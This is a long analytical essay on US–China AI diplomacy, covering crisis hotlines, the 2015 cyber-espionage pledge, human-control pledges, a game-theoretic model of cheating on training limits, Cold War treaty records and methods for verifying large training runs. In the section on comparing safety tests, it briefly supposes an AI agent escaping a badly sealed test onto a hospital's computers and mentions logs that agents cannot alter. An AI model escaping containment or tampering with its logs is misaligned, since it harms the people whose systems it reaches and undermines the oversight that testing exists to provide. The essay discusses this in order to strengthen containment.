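To curb harassment between American and Soviet warships, the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement required captains to keep their distance and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at passing ships. Crews could see whether the other side complied, and the two navies met every year to review complaints. Neither navy gave up a ship, and both had an interest in avoiding a collision that might start a war. Ruhl notes that an American commission on AI proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems, and that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, has pointed to the 1972 agreement as a model.

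The American experience with Beijing has been worse. Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. China also left a separate military telephone link unused when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, and during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. Calls on the military link require 48 hours' notice, which is too slow for responding to software that can cross a network in seconds.

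The military link between the US and China has not always failed. In 2020, American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack, and General Mark Milley reportedly used the link to assure his counterpart that none was coming. The failures are hard to blame on equipment, because refusing to answer is a way to show anger and appeals partly because it is visible.

Elmgren and Koh would put the AI channel in civilian agencies, which they consider less exposed to political shocks, and keep it in regular use between emergencies. Their advice about regular use is stronger. Civilian control alone is a weak safeguard, since the calls that failed in 1999 and 2001 were on the hotline between the two capitals, and the military link did not yet exist. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing group modeled on the regular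 meetings at which American and Chinese officers review encounters at sea. The group would define incidents, exchange information, set the procedure for warnings and examine each case afterwards. The naval meetings seem to recover from quarrels. After months of trade tension, officers met in Hawaii in November 2025 and reviewed typical encounters between their ships and aircraft, according to a Reuters report relayed in 24 Chasa's *САЩ и Китай проведоха преговори за морска сигурност в Хавай*. The Chinese navy still condemned American patrols in its statement on the meeting.

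### The 2015 promise on commercial spying

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through computer networks to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage for national security. It had no inspectors, but private security companies could detect breaches because they investigate break-ins for their customers and often recognise the intruders.

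One of them, FireEye, reported in June 2016 that network compromises by the suspected Chinese groups it followed had fallen from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. FireEye dated the decline from the middle of 2014, more than a year before the two presidents made their brief agreement, so the agreement cannot fully explain it. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014, the Obama administration was threatening sanctions by the summer of 2015, and Xi was reorganising his armed forces. Some hackers may also have become harder to detect.

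The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was well outside the bounds of the agreement. A month later the United States charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusation.

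The agreement probably helped to consolidate a fall that threats had already begun, rather than causing all of it, and it lost its effect as relations worsened. Outsiders were able to notice both the fall and the relapse, which is encouraging for a promise about AI misuse. The exemption for national security is a warning, though, because a stolen engine design can serve both an airliner manufacturer and an air force, and an AI model is at least as versatile.

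### Keeping a human in charge

Pledges of human control over weapons have no such observers. "Involvement" could mean that a person examines every target and decides whether to strike it, or that the machine chooses the target and a person has ten seconds to object. On the loosest of Bessent's three versions, human involvement could end once an officer approved the operation. An army could describe any of these arrangements as keeping a human involved, even though they would produce very different wars.

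Armies will not let foreigners watch real operations. Even an inspector in the command post could confirm only that somebody had pressed a button, and could not easily tell whether that person had enough information to refuse or would have been punished for refusing. The fear of retaliation in kind therefore does less to keep governments compliant, because a government that cannot see whether its rival complies may assume the worst and loosen its own rules first.

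How much this matters depends on how much a country gains from acting quickly. A country whose nuclear forces can survive a first strike loses little by giving its president time to think, and has good reason to fear that a faulty program will order a launch, so it benefits from human control whatever its rival does. But against a swarm of drones, an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Ruhl notes that Chinese experts write of a "battlefield singularity" and Western ones of "hyperwar", meaning combat too fast for people to follow.

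The nuclear pledge of 2024 is therefore much more credible than the newer one on military decisions in general. It is also simpler, and Lamberth and Scharre find that wartime rules with exceptions have fared worse than complete bans. People still overstate it, as the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) does when it says the two sides agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. They promised only that humans would control the decision to use the weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that the accord mattered as "a breaking of the seal", which is a fair claim for a first agreement, whether or not it changed any weapon.

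A vague pledge can still have some effect inside a government. Officers who object to a fully automatic system can cite their own president's words, and lawyers can write them into orders and purchasing rules. If both leaders have said that a person must authorise any major attack, the pledge may also give a government whose drone fires by mistake an accepted way to disown the act, although a government that fired on purpose could use the same excuse. Xi again left the military meaning open when he said, on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control" (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

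### Comparing safety tests

Exchanging methods for testing models requires even less trust, because each country can benefit from the other's caution. An agent that escapes from a badly sealed test in Hangzhou could end up on a hospital's computers in Ohio. American engineers might gain by explaining how to isolate a test network, how to store logs where the agents cannot alter them, and when to shut a test down, even if they learned nothing in return.

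The Carnegie Endowment (2026) advises both sides to withhold some details of their tests, including how they try to coax sensitive data out of models and the specialised knowledge they feed into models in fields such as biology. A safety team can use a description of how to check whether a model can help with a pathogen, but the test questions and correct answers would help someone make one. Sharing software flaws that a model finds during a cyber test carries a similar risk. Carnegie wants American officials to consult the developers about what to withhold, while remembering that the companies have their own interests.

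Even with such limits, critics can reasonably object that talks leak knowledge, since safety and capability overlap. A method that keeps an agent on task also makes it a better worker, and perhaps a better weapon, and a developer can use a good test as a training target. The leak is probably small if the two sides discuss only procedures for containment and reporting, many of which companies already publish. It would grow if they compared results on particular models.

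The other complaint is that Beijing would use talks to buy time. People who attended the 2024 Geneva talks said the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Elmgren and Koh also acknowledge that China has demanded concessions for taking part in earlier channels. But talks buy Beijing time only if Washington holds back while they last, and Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. Sullivan said Chinese officials, for their part, naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap", which is a good reason to begin with exchanges that don't limit capabilities.

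MacCarthy would begin there too, without expecting to reach an agreement. Eventually he wants a neutral body to set standards for cyber risks, biological weapons and loss of control, and authorised auditors to test models before release. That kind of agreement would depend on inspection, and somebody would have to trust the auditors.

Analysts disagree about whether the dialogue should aim that high. McGuire has argued for agreements that would constrain China's AI development in exchange for "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this would turn a conversation about reducing risk into something like an arms control negotiation. Triolo would settle for a "crisis management mechanism", which could begin while each government still suspected the other of cheating. McGuire's agreements would require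 each government to give up something it values and to know that the other had done the same.

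## When rivals accept limits on what they build

The agreements that McGuire wants, in which both countries accept limits on their AI development, would give each of them a reason to cheat. If the United States and China promised to train no model above a certain size, each would be safer from the other's next model. But each would do better still if it carried on in secret while the other stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It has four outcomes, and the letters stand for what each outcome is worth to a government:

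- **R**: both countries hold back.
- **T**: this country cheats while the other holds back.
- **P**: both countries race.
- **S**: this country holds back while the other cheats.

Each government would most like to race while the other accepts limits. Its second choice is for both to accept limits, its third is for both to race, and its last is to accept limits alone. If the two countries faced the choice only once, both would race, because each does better by racing whatever the other does. Both would then be worse off than if both had accepted limits. An agreement can last only because the choice recurs, and a government that discovers cheating can go back to racing.

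### How quickly cheating must come to light

Suppose the governments choose every quarter whether to keep to the limits, and each gives the next quarter d times the weight of the present one, where d is less than 1. One starts to cheat. The other finds out after k quarters and races from then on.

A government that keeps the agreement receives R every quarter, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A cheat receives T for k quarters and P for good afterwards, which adds up to [T(1 − d^k) + P × d^k]/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement pays at least as well when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Cancelling the common denominator and rearranging gives the condition:

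d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The left side shrinks as discovery takes longer, and the right side grows with the payoff from cheating. If R is 3, P is 1 and d is 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 30 in total. If T is 5, the right side is 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is about 0.53 and 0.9^7 is about 0.48, cheating is worth less than keeping the agreement if it is discovered within six quarters. It is worth 28.7 if discovered after six quarters and 30.9 if discovered after seven. If T is 10, the right side rises to 0.78 and discovery has to come within two quarters.

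The deadline applies to the other government's response, so a year of argument over ambiguous evidence does as much damage as a year of successful hiding. Impatience also shortens the deadline. Leaders who believe the next two years will settle the AI race give later years little weight, and with d at 0.8 the six quarters in the first example shrink to three. S does not appear in the condition, but it can prevent an agreement, because a government that expects ruin if the other side cheats may refuse to sign.

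All this assumes that a country caught cheating falls back to P. Suppose instead that a secret training run produced a model that could permanently cripple the other country's networks. The cheating country would then keep receiving more than R after discovery, the right side of the condition would exceed 1, and no deadline would be short enough for later punishment to deter it. The other government would have to find the run before it finished.

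*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes conflicting views on how large the prize could be. James Fearon doubts that even AI with human-level abilities across the board would allow a reliable first strike against a nuclear power, since nobody could rehearse the attack and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons around and keep systems off the network. Vaynman and Volpe expect any lead to be short and its size uncertain. Karl Mueller thinks stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, and he notes that companies have strong incentives to exaggerate its power to attract investment. If he is right, a laboratory's claims could lead a president to believe T is enormous when it is actually small.

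A deadline for detecting cheating that is short enough at the start of an agreement may be too long later. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers a pause in which the follower begins six months behind and both countries stop improving their models but continue safety research. A follower that secretly resumed on the first day would need 12 months to catch the halted leader. But both countries' data centres keep growing during the pause, so a follower that waited a year before cheating would need only 8.6 months, and one that waited two years would need 5.7. Inspectors who took ten months to find a secret programme would be in time if the cheating began on the first day, but too late if it began a year into the pause.

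In the notation used here, Gan's payoffs are 2.5 for R, 3.2 for T, 1.0 for P and 0.6 for S. Cheating becomes worse than complying once the chance of timely discovery exceeds (T − R)/(T − P), the same ratio as before, which is about 32 per cent here. That threshold is surprisingly low, but at that level a government that cheated anyway would escape timely discovery about two times in three.

Monitoring has to improve as the time to respond shrinks, and neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from cooperating. In Gan's example, the cost exceeds that gain after 18.9 months. Halving the cost extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. The AI Futures Project proposal that Gan set out to test calls for a five-year pause.

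The figures have more decimal places than anyone's knowledge justifies. Gan calls the example illustrative and says that no evidence guides some of its values. He discloses that he used Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the halted leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. Cheating helps the follower there only if a temporary lead is useful in itself. Despite these doubts, the general point holds that when computing power keeps growing, a long pause needs faster detection at the end than at the beginning.

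According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), if each side could check the other's compliance almost in real time, a government that broke out of the limits would have to complete some decisive action extremely quickly, perhaps within hours. Such an action is much harder to imagine than one that takes a year to prepare.

### What makes a limit desirable and feasible

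The prisoner's dilemma assumes that a government knows what it is giving up and can tell whether it has kept its word. Lamberth and Scharre examine both assumptions. In their account, governments' desire for a limit depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its horror, which includes its tendency to destabilise relations between states. Whether the limit can work depends on how clear its terms are, whether each country can comply and check on the others, and how many countries have to join.

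Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, yet most governments have renounced chemical weapons while nuclear disarmament remains out of reach. Lamberth and Scharre attribute this to the unique political usefulness of nuclear weapons, and conclude that arms control most often succeeds with weapons that are not especially valuable. This suggests that limits on AI will be hard to agree on, because many armed forces expect it to change warfare.

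The four levels of agreement meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Level | What a government gives up | Clear terms? | Able to comply? | Able to check? | Who has to join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging views | Almost nothing | Hardly needed | Yes | Yes, an empty chair is obvious | The two governments |
| Warning of incidents | Some secrecy and pride | Not yet | Only if companies report | Sometimes, when the victim notices | The two governments and their companies |
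| Rules of conduct | Little for nuclear launches, perhaps a lot for fast combat | Clearer for nuclear launches | Mostly, though commanders may slip | Rarely | Two for a start, many for cheap drones |
| Limits on compute or capability | Possibly the most valuable models of the next decade | Yes for a number of FLOP, less so for capability | Yes, with laws that bind companies | Partly, with access to data centres | Few at first, more as chips and methods spread |

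Governments could make rules of conduct easier to check by basing them on features an observer can see. Lamberth and Scharre suggest banning all small armed drones, instead of only those that choose their own targets, because an observer can see a drone's size and weapon but not its software. Several Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile regardless of warhead. Such bans take away the harmless version of a weapon along with the dangerous one. The method also does not help with nuclear command systems, because an outsider would have nothing to observe.

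Compute limits offer something physical to check, but they would restrict what both governments most want to build. A fixed threshold also becomes less effective over time. Lamberth and Scharre report that between 2012 and 2021 the compute needed to reach a given score on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months. If that rate applied to frontier models, then after three years a training run just below the threshold could match one that would originally have needed sixteen times as much compute. The parties would have to keep lowering the threshold and renegotiate each time.

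A compute limit does have one practical advantage in that it can survive some leakage. Training a frontier model takes many thousands more chips than a smuggler can fit in a suitcase, whereas a suitcase of nerve agent is already a weapon.

### Dodge and Hochberg's case against treaties

In July 2026, Dodge and Hochberg published the best-known recent case against AI arms control, followed by a slightly longer journal version. They first argue that American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty on American companies, and that Beijing knows this. The Communist Party, they say, would make sure that Chinese developers ignored the same terms. As evidence, they cite China's conduct under trade agreements and the German and Soviet records discussed below.

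This argument has some merit. An American laboratory that broke a treaty would have to worry about whistleblowers, journalists, shareholders and congressional committees, few of whom could expose a Chinese laboratory. In the formula, k would be short for an American violation and long for a Chinese one. But Beijing could use its control over companies to enforce compliance as well as to organise cheating, so the argument depends on a judgement of what Beijing wants. American law also allows Washington to leave a treaty that the other side is breaking. The United States legally withdrew from major arms treaties in 2002 and 2019.

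Dodge and Hochberg's second argument is that limits favour the follower. They say China is behind in models and in the hardware to run them, and would gain by slowing everyone else down "while China tries to speed up". This mostly repeats their first argument, since China could speed up only by cheating. If both countries obeyed a pause, the gap between them would stay the same. Dodge and Hochberg are right about caps on the size of models, however, because a cap would stop the leader at once while the follower could legally keep advancing to the same limit. The American lead could then disappear without anyone cheating.

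Their third argument is that AI cannot be counted and capped like missiles. It comes from the section on the state of AI, which Claude largely wrote from ideas and a structure that one author had worked out in conversation with it. Claude's role does not affect whether the argument is sound, but the section's facts need checking, and at least one is wrong. According to the section, the American and Chinese AI plans of July 2025 both make the mistake of treating AI as a weapon to count and cap. But the American plan is about building faster, the Chinese plan is about international cooperation, and neither proposes a ceiling on models or computing power.

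The argument about counting is stronger than that example. It shows why an inspector could not separate permitted from forbidden uses of a finished model. An inspector might still be able to find a very large training run, which is a different task that the next section covers.

The same part of the article cites Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology, as a precedent for agreements that spread what they were supposed to control. India did make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor supplied by Canada, with heavy water from the United States. But that was a programme for sharing technology, and the suppliers had accepted a promise of peaceful use without inspections. It is a good warning against giving Beijing model weights to secure an agreement, but weak evidence against limits on training.

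In the journal version of their paper, Dodge and Hochberg say there is an "essentially zero" chance that any treaty would limit cutting-edge work in autocratic countries. They also claim that under arms control, the side that cheated learned more about the restricted weapons than the side that complied.

### What happened under earlier treaties

Their historical case consists of Versailles and the Soviet and Russian record, for which they cite a State Department compliance report from April 2025. Such a report is a good guide to who broke which treaty. But whether the treaties were a mistake also depends on how much danger each one removed, which often doesn't match how well it was obeyed.

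The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to an army of 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks, submarines or military aircraft. Allied inspectors supervised the destruction of German weapons and reported violations until they left in 1927. Meanwhile the German army secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union, and a British newspaper exposed part of that cooperation in 1926. In March 1935 Hitler announced conscription and an air force. Three months later Britain signed a naval agreement that let Germany build a navy well beyond the treaty's limits.

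Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that the other powers knew of the violations but lacked the will to act, so the failure was one of enforcement, not detection. In the model, Germany kept collecting T because nobody switched to P. Versailles was also an odd case of arms control, since the winners imposed it on the loser without accepting similar limits themselves. Germany therefore had little reason to value R. The treaty still kept the German army small for more than a decade, and its worst failure came after the inspectors had left.

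The Soviet biological weapons programme, which Dodge and Hochberg do not name, fits their prediction better than the cases they do name. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned the weapons but provided for no inspections. The United States had already ended its offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention, then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced suspicions in 1980, but the scale of the programme became clear only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed in 1992.

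One side complied and the other cheated for well over a decade, which is what Dodge and Hochberg expect from an AI treaty. The convention's most important failure was that the danger grew while it was in force. The Americans lost less than they might have, since they had given up a weapon they thought they could do without and still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that gave up frontier AI on the same terms, with no inspections, would take a much bigger risk.

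The Soviet Union broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in the interior of the country, where the treaty did not allow it. American satellites spotted the site in 1983, before the radar could work. Moscow admitted the breach in 1989 and dismantled the radar. The treaty stayed in force despite the breach until 2002, when the United States withdrew because it wanted missile defences.

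The limits on offensive weapons worked better. Under START I, signed in 1991, each side cut its strategic warheads from a little over 10,000 to 6,000, by the treaty's counting rules. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, and both met the limit on time in 2018. It also allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that arms control kept the complying side ignorant. After relations collapsed over Ukraine, Russia refused inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026.

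A treaty can also fail without cheating. In 1972 the first strategic arms agreement, SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union put several warheads on each missile, and their arsenals grew through the 1970s within the agreement's limits. Under a cap on training compute, AI developers could similarly keep advancing by spending more on algorithms or on running finished models for longer.

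In the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet, and inspectors had verified the destruction. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and later deployed the missile, and the United States withdrew in 2019. The missile did not give Russia a decisive advantage. If it had, the five years between accusation and withdrawal would have been disastrous. By the time the United States withdrew, Europeans had lived for a quarter of a century without most of the weapons that frightened them in the 1980s.

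Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents under international inspection, and the United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in 2023. But there have been serious violations. Syria joined in 2013, gave up the stocks it declared, and used sarin again in 2017. In 2018 a Russian nerve agent poisoned a former spy in the English city of Salisbury. These violations killed people, but they involved a small fraction of the chemical weapons that the world's armies once held.

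This record supports Dodge and Hochberg's claim that Moscow was dishonest more than their claim that treaties are useless. Moscow broke at least four of these agreements, but three of the four still removed weapons or kept a dangerous programme from being completed. The exception is the biological convention, which had no inspectors. There is less evidence about China. After its 2015 promise on commercial spying, intrusions stayed low at first but later returned, which suggests that Beijing keeps agreements while relations are good and breaking them would hurt its interests.

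The lesson for AI is still not very encouraging. In most of the successful cases, cheating brought an advantage only slowly. A hidden missile, for example, added little to an arsenal that could already destroy a country. A hidden frontier model might also add little, or it might outweigh everything the other side had kept, and negotiators would have to decide which before they had seen one.

### Agreement without trust

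Dodge and Hochberg write that China will join an AI agreement only if its leaders expect it to give them an advantage over others. A milder version of that claim is true of every government, including the American one. A treaty has to leave both parties better off than a race would, but they don't have to like or believe each other. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the agreements above while aiming thousands of warheads at each other.

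The two sides' main disagreement is over whether Beijing prefers a joint pause (R) to a race (P). If Chinese leaders would rather race, because they expect to win or think the dangers are exaggerated, better inspection will not produce a worthwhile treaty. Gan assumes a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe when both countries pause and 40 per cent when both race, so each government gains 1.5 from cooperating. If the chance is instead 10 per cent in every case, his formulas give a gain of only 0.6, and the chance of discovery needed to deter cheating rises from about a third to two-thirds. With the monitoring burden he assumes, the agreement would then fail from the start.

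Shared fear therefore matters at least as much as inspection. The Chinese delegation reportedly showed little fear in Geneva in 2024, and neither Xi nor Trump has since said that he would give up a more capable model for safety. There is little evidence so far that either government prefers a mutual limit to a race it might win. The lack of such a preference would explain why no limit exists more simply than an expectation of cheating would.

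In Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe are sceptical of traditional arms control but still see room for something narrower. They think both governments would benefit if their military AI remained easy to tell apart from civilian AI, since each could then judge the other's forces with less guesswork. They propose an "AI cartel", in which the leading states and companies agree on distinct hardware, markers or safety protocols for military systems. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from lucrative markets. But an army with something to hide could leave the marker off, so the idea would work best for equipment that others can see and examine.

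Lamberth and Scharre argue that even partly successful agreements can improve stability and reduce suffering. The fair comparison is with the race that would happen without them. If a limit forced a secret Chinese programme to use a tenth of the chips it would have used openly, the United States would face a slower rival even though China was cheating.

That bargain is safe only for a country that can protect itself if the other side cheats. The United States survived the Soviet biological weapons programme because it had kept other means of deterrence. Under an AI limit, it would need good network defences, chips and engineers ready to resume training, and leaders willing to order that training without proof of cheating. The Allies did not stop German rearmament in 1935, even though Germany had announced it openly.

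## How a limit on large training runs could be checked

A government can respond to cheating only if it finds out in time, and with a secret training run it may have just a few months. War on the Rocks uses as its test case an agreement under which large training runs would be declared in advance and monitored. Such an agreement defines exactly what would count as a breach. Monitors would have to find very large computations that had not been declared, but would not have to judge whether a model was dangerous or what an army meant to do with it.

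### Why monitor training

Training is the last stage at which a frontier model depends on a large, expensive computing facility. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early, detailed plan for monitoring training. (Chinchilla is a language model DeepMind trained in 2022.) Shavit points out that after training, a copy of the weights can run even on consumer graphics chips, because running a model requires far less communication between chips than training it.

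Training also produces evidence before anyone can use the model. According to War on the Rocks, a system that detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". The article treats training compute as a good thing to monitor for now, but not forever, because developers can also improve models in other ways.

### How large a large run is

Four numbers determine the compute in a training run:

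C = N × F × u × t

- **C** is the total number of operations, in FLOP.
- **N** is the number of chips.
- **F** is the number of operations a chip can perform each second at its peak.
- **u** is the share of that peak the chips actually achieve. It is well below 1 because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.
- **t** is the length of the run in seconds.

A limit could be set at 10^26 FLOP, the level at which President Biden's 2023 executive order required American developers to report their training runs. NVIDIA's H100 chip has a peak of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent use it performs 4 × 10^14, so a run of that size would take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. A cluster of 30,000 H100s would finish in 96 days. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, uses about 1.3 kilowatts, which is about as much as an American household,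 the cluster would draw roughly 40 megawatts (MW).

With newer chips, the installation can be smaller. NVIDIA's B200 performs about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second in the same 16-bit arithmetic, and twice as many if the developer stores the numbers less precisely, in 8 bits. The table assumes 2 kilowatts for each B200 and keeps u at 40 per cent, which is probably generous for 8-bit training.

| Chip and arithmetic | Chip-days for 10^26 FLOP | Chips needed to finish in 96 days | Approximate power |
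|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 2.9 million | 30,000 | 40 MW |
| B200, 16-bit | 1.3 million | 13,300 | 27 MW |
| B200, 8-bit | 0.64 million | 6,700 | 13 MW |

A government could also use fewer chips for longer. About 7,900 H100s would complete the run in a year, but the monitors would have a year to find them, and the model might be out of date when it was finished.

How easily a limit could be checked depends most on where the threshold is set. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human ability, published a draft treaty in 2025 that would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. About 300 H100 chips could complete a run of that size in 96 days while drawing less than half a megawatt.

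### What monitors would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divide the job into four questions:

1. Did the declared work happen as declared?
2. Did that work obey the rules?
3. Did the declared data centres do anything else on a large scale?
4. Does anyone have a large data centre or collection of chips that they have not declared?

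A government that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest part of the monitoring. Even excellent records from every declared data centre would not help monitors detect a training run at an undeclared one hidden in a mountain.

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors that measure things such as power, whistle-blower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They argue that each complete layer could in principle provide enough evidence to answer all four questions, so the system would still work if one failed. Six layers offer less assurance than the number suggests, because the first three still have unsolved technical problems and the other three depend on people who may hide the truth out of loyalty or fear, or lie convincingly.

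The following table lists the methods roughly in the order they would apply to a chip. It also includes satellites, which Baker and colleagues count only as a supplement.

| Method | What goes in | What it can show | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Serial numbers, sales and delivery records | Who has the chips, and where | Companies keep records, but a joint register is only a proposal |
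| Satellites and power data | Images, electricity use, building permits | Where large data centres are | In use |
| Records made by chips | Signed logs or fingerprints of the work | What a chip did | Commercial security features exist, but logs that could withstand a hostile state are only a proposal |
| Network taps | Samples of the traffic between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Early prototypes |
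| Recomputation and power sensors | Training records, electrical measurements | Whether the declared work is real and accounts for the chips' time | Early prototypes and laboratory tests |
| Inspections | Visits and random samples of chips | Whether equipment and records are genuine | Routine at nuclear sites, only a proposal for AI |
| Whistle-blowers and intelligence | Testimony, intercepted messages, documents | Anything that a participant knows | Intelligence in use, but a joint whistle-blower programme is only a proposal |

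### Counting chips from factory to data centre

Few factories can make advanced AI chips, so a count could start there. The maker would enter each chip's serial number in a register, and every later owner would report where it went. In Baker and colleagues' version, inspectors would check random samples of chips from manufacture until destruction. People who owned only a few chips could be exempt.

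A register would help with the fourth question by making it hard to assemble a secret cluster from new chips. It would not show what the chips computed, and it would have to be extremely accurate. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The 30,000 chips in the example are about one in 670 of these, so a register that was 99 per cent complete could miss several such clusters.

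Smuggled chips and chips sold before the register began would cause the most trouble. Baker and colleagues hope that owners could still prove where many existing chips are. Each side would also need access to the other's production records, since American sales figures do not cover chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that if the two governments gained control of new supply, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

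### Finding data centres from outside

Analysts can look for data centres without anyone's permission. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellite surveillance reliably detects sites above 10 MW (about 10,000 H100s) but may miss smaller ones. Cooling equipment is the clearest sign of a data centre.

An H100 cluster that drew 40 MW at a single site would therefore be easy to find. The B200 cluster, at 13 MW, is close to the limit of detection, and if its owner split it between two sites, both might go unnoticed. For the clusters in MIRI's draft treaty, satellites would be nearly useless, and verification would depend almost entirely on the chip register and informants.

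Even large sites take work to identify. Epoch AI searched permits, company documents and satellite images and found facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's frontier chips. It used public sources and concentrated on the largest and most visible facilities, so the remaining chips are not necessarily at secret sites. An intelligence agency with better satellites and intercepted communications should find more. But *How to Catch a GPU* also reports an estimate, with only 70 per cent confidence, of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and that covers only sites whose owners call them data centres.

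Locating a data centre does not show what it is being used for. Large training runs draw a lot of power at a steady rate, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that climate simulation, molecular modelling and financial modelling can look similar when power use is the only evidence. A data centre could also be hidden underground or underwater. Baker and colleagues reply that such unusual construction needs specialist builders, which increases the number of people who could reveal the site.

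### Records of what the chips did

For billing and maintenance, cloud companies already record how many chips a customer used, for how long, how the chips were connected, and how much power and network capacity they took. An honest provider could use these records to spot an undeclared job on 30,000 chips almost at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that automatic sorting of such records becomes less accurate when a developer spreads training across several providers. A provider working with its government could also alter the records.

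Shavit wanted the chips to keep records that their owners could not falsify. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would save a short digital fingerprint of the piece of the model then in its memory. The timing has to be random so that a developer can't swap in innocent weights just before each fingerprint is taken. The developer would keep the full training history, including the data and settings, and an inspector could later take a fingerprint from the chip and demand the history that had produced it. Shavit admitted that he had no straightforward way to tell training from other heavy computing, so owners would have to exempt some chips from the system at first. Many of the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold in 2023 also lacked the necessary security features.

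Newer chips have "confidential computing", a set of hardware features that lets two parties run an agreed program on private data while each sees only the result. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The participants inspected the code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Harack, a researcher at Oxford, thinks the technology is good enough to start with for commercial models, but he would not count on it to withstand a determined attempt by the United States or China to break it.

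Baker and colleagues give reasons for that caution. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a security component made by Intel, despite its high certification. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in its own and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new software, but not flaws in the silicon. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The Chinese government would also have to trust features designed by NVIDIA, and the American government features designed by Huawei.

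Separate recording devices avoid part of this problem, since engineers from both countries could design them together and keep them simple. Network taps would sit on the cables and record samples of what the chips send to each other. Training on many chips involves constant traffic, and a hidden job would add traffic beyond what the declared job produces. But taps near the edge of a cluster miss much of what happens inside it. Capturing everything would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware next to the chips, according to Baker and colleagues. Monitors would also need the keys to any encrypted traffic.

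*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (June 2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would capture a cluster's traffic for later checking, but the design is still schematic. The engineering company Amodo has more hardware. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that uses network taps and recomputation on a rack of NVIDIA H200s. One rack is a sensible start, but the reference run would fill many hundreds of racks.

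### Checking that the declared job is the real one

A developer might declare a small run to cover a large one, or supply a false training history. Monitors could test the history by choosing short segments at random, rerunning them on chips they trust and comparing the results. This would take a manageable amount of computing. Repeating 1 per cent of the reference run would take about 29,000 chip-days, or 300 H100s for the length of the run.

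If 5 per cent of the segments were false, 100 random checks would miss all of them only 0.6 per cent of the time (0.95^100), provided each check could reliably identify a false segment. That is difficult because two runs of the same program rarely give identical numbers on this kind of hardware. Monitors therefore have to allow some difference, and a developer might invent a training history that stays within the allowance. Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes among the problems that researchers still have to solve.

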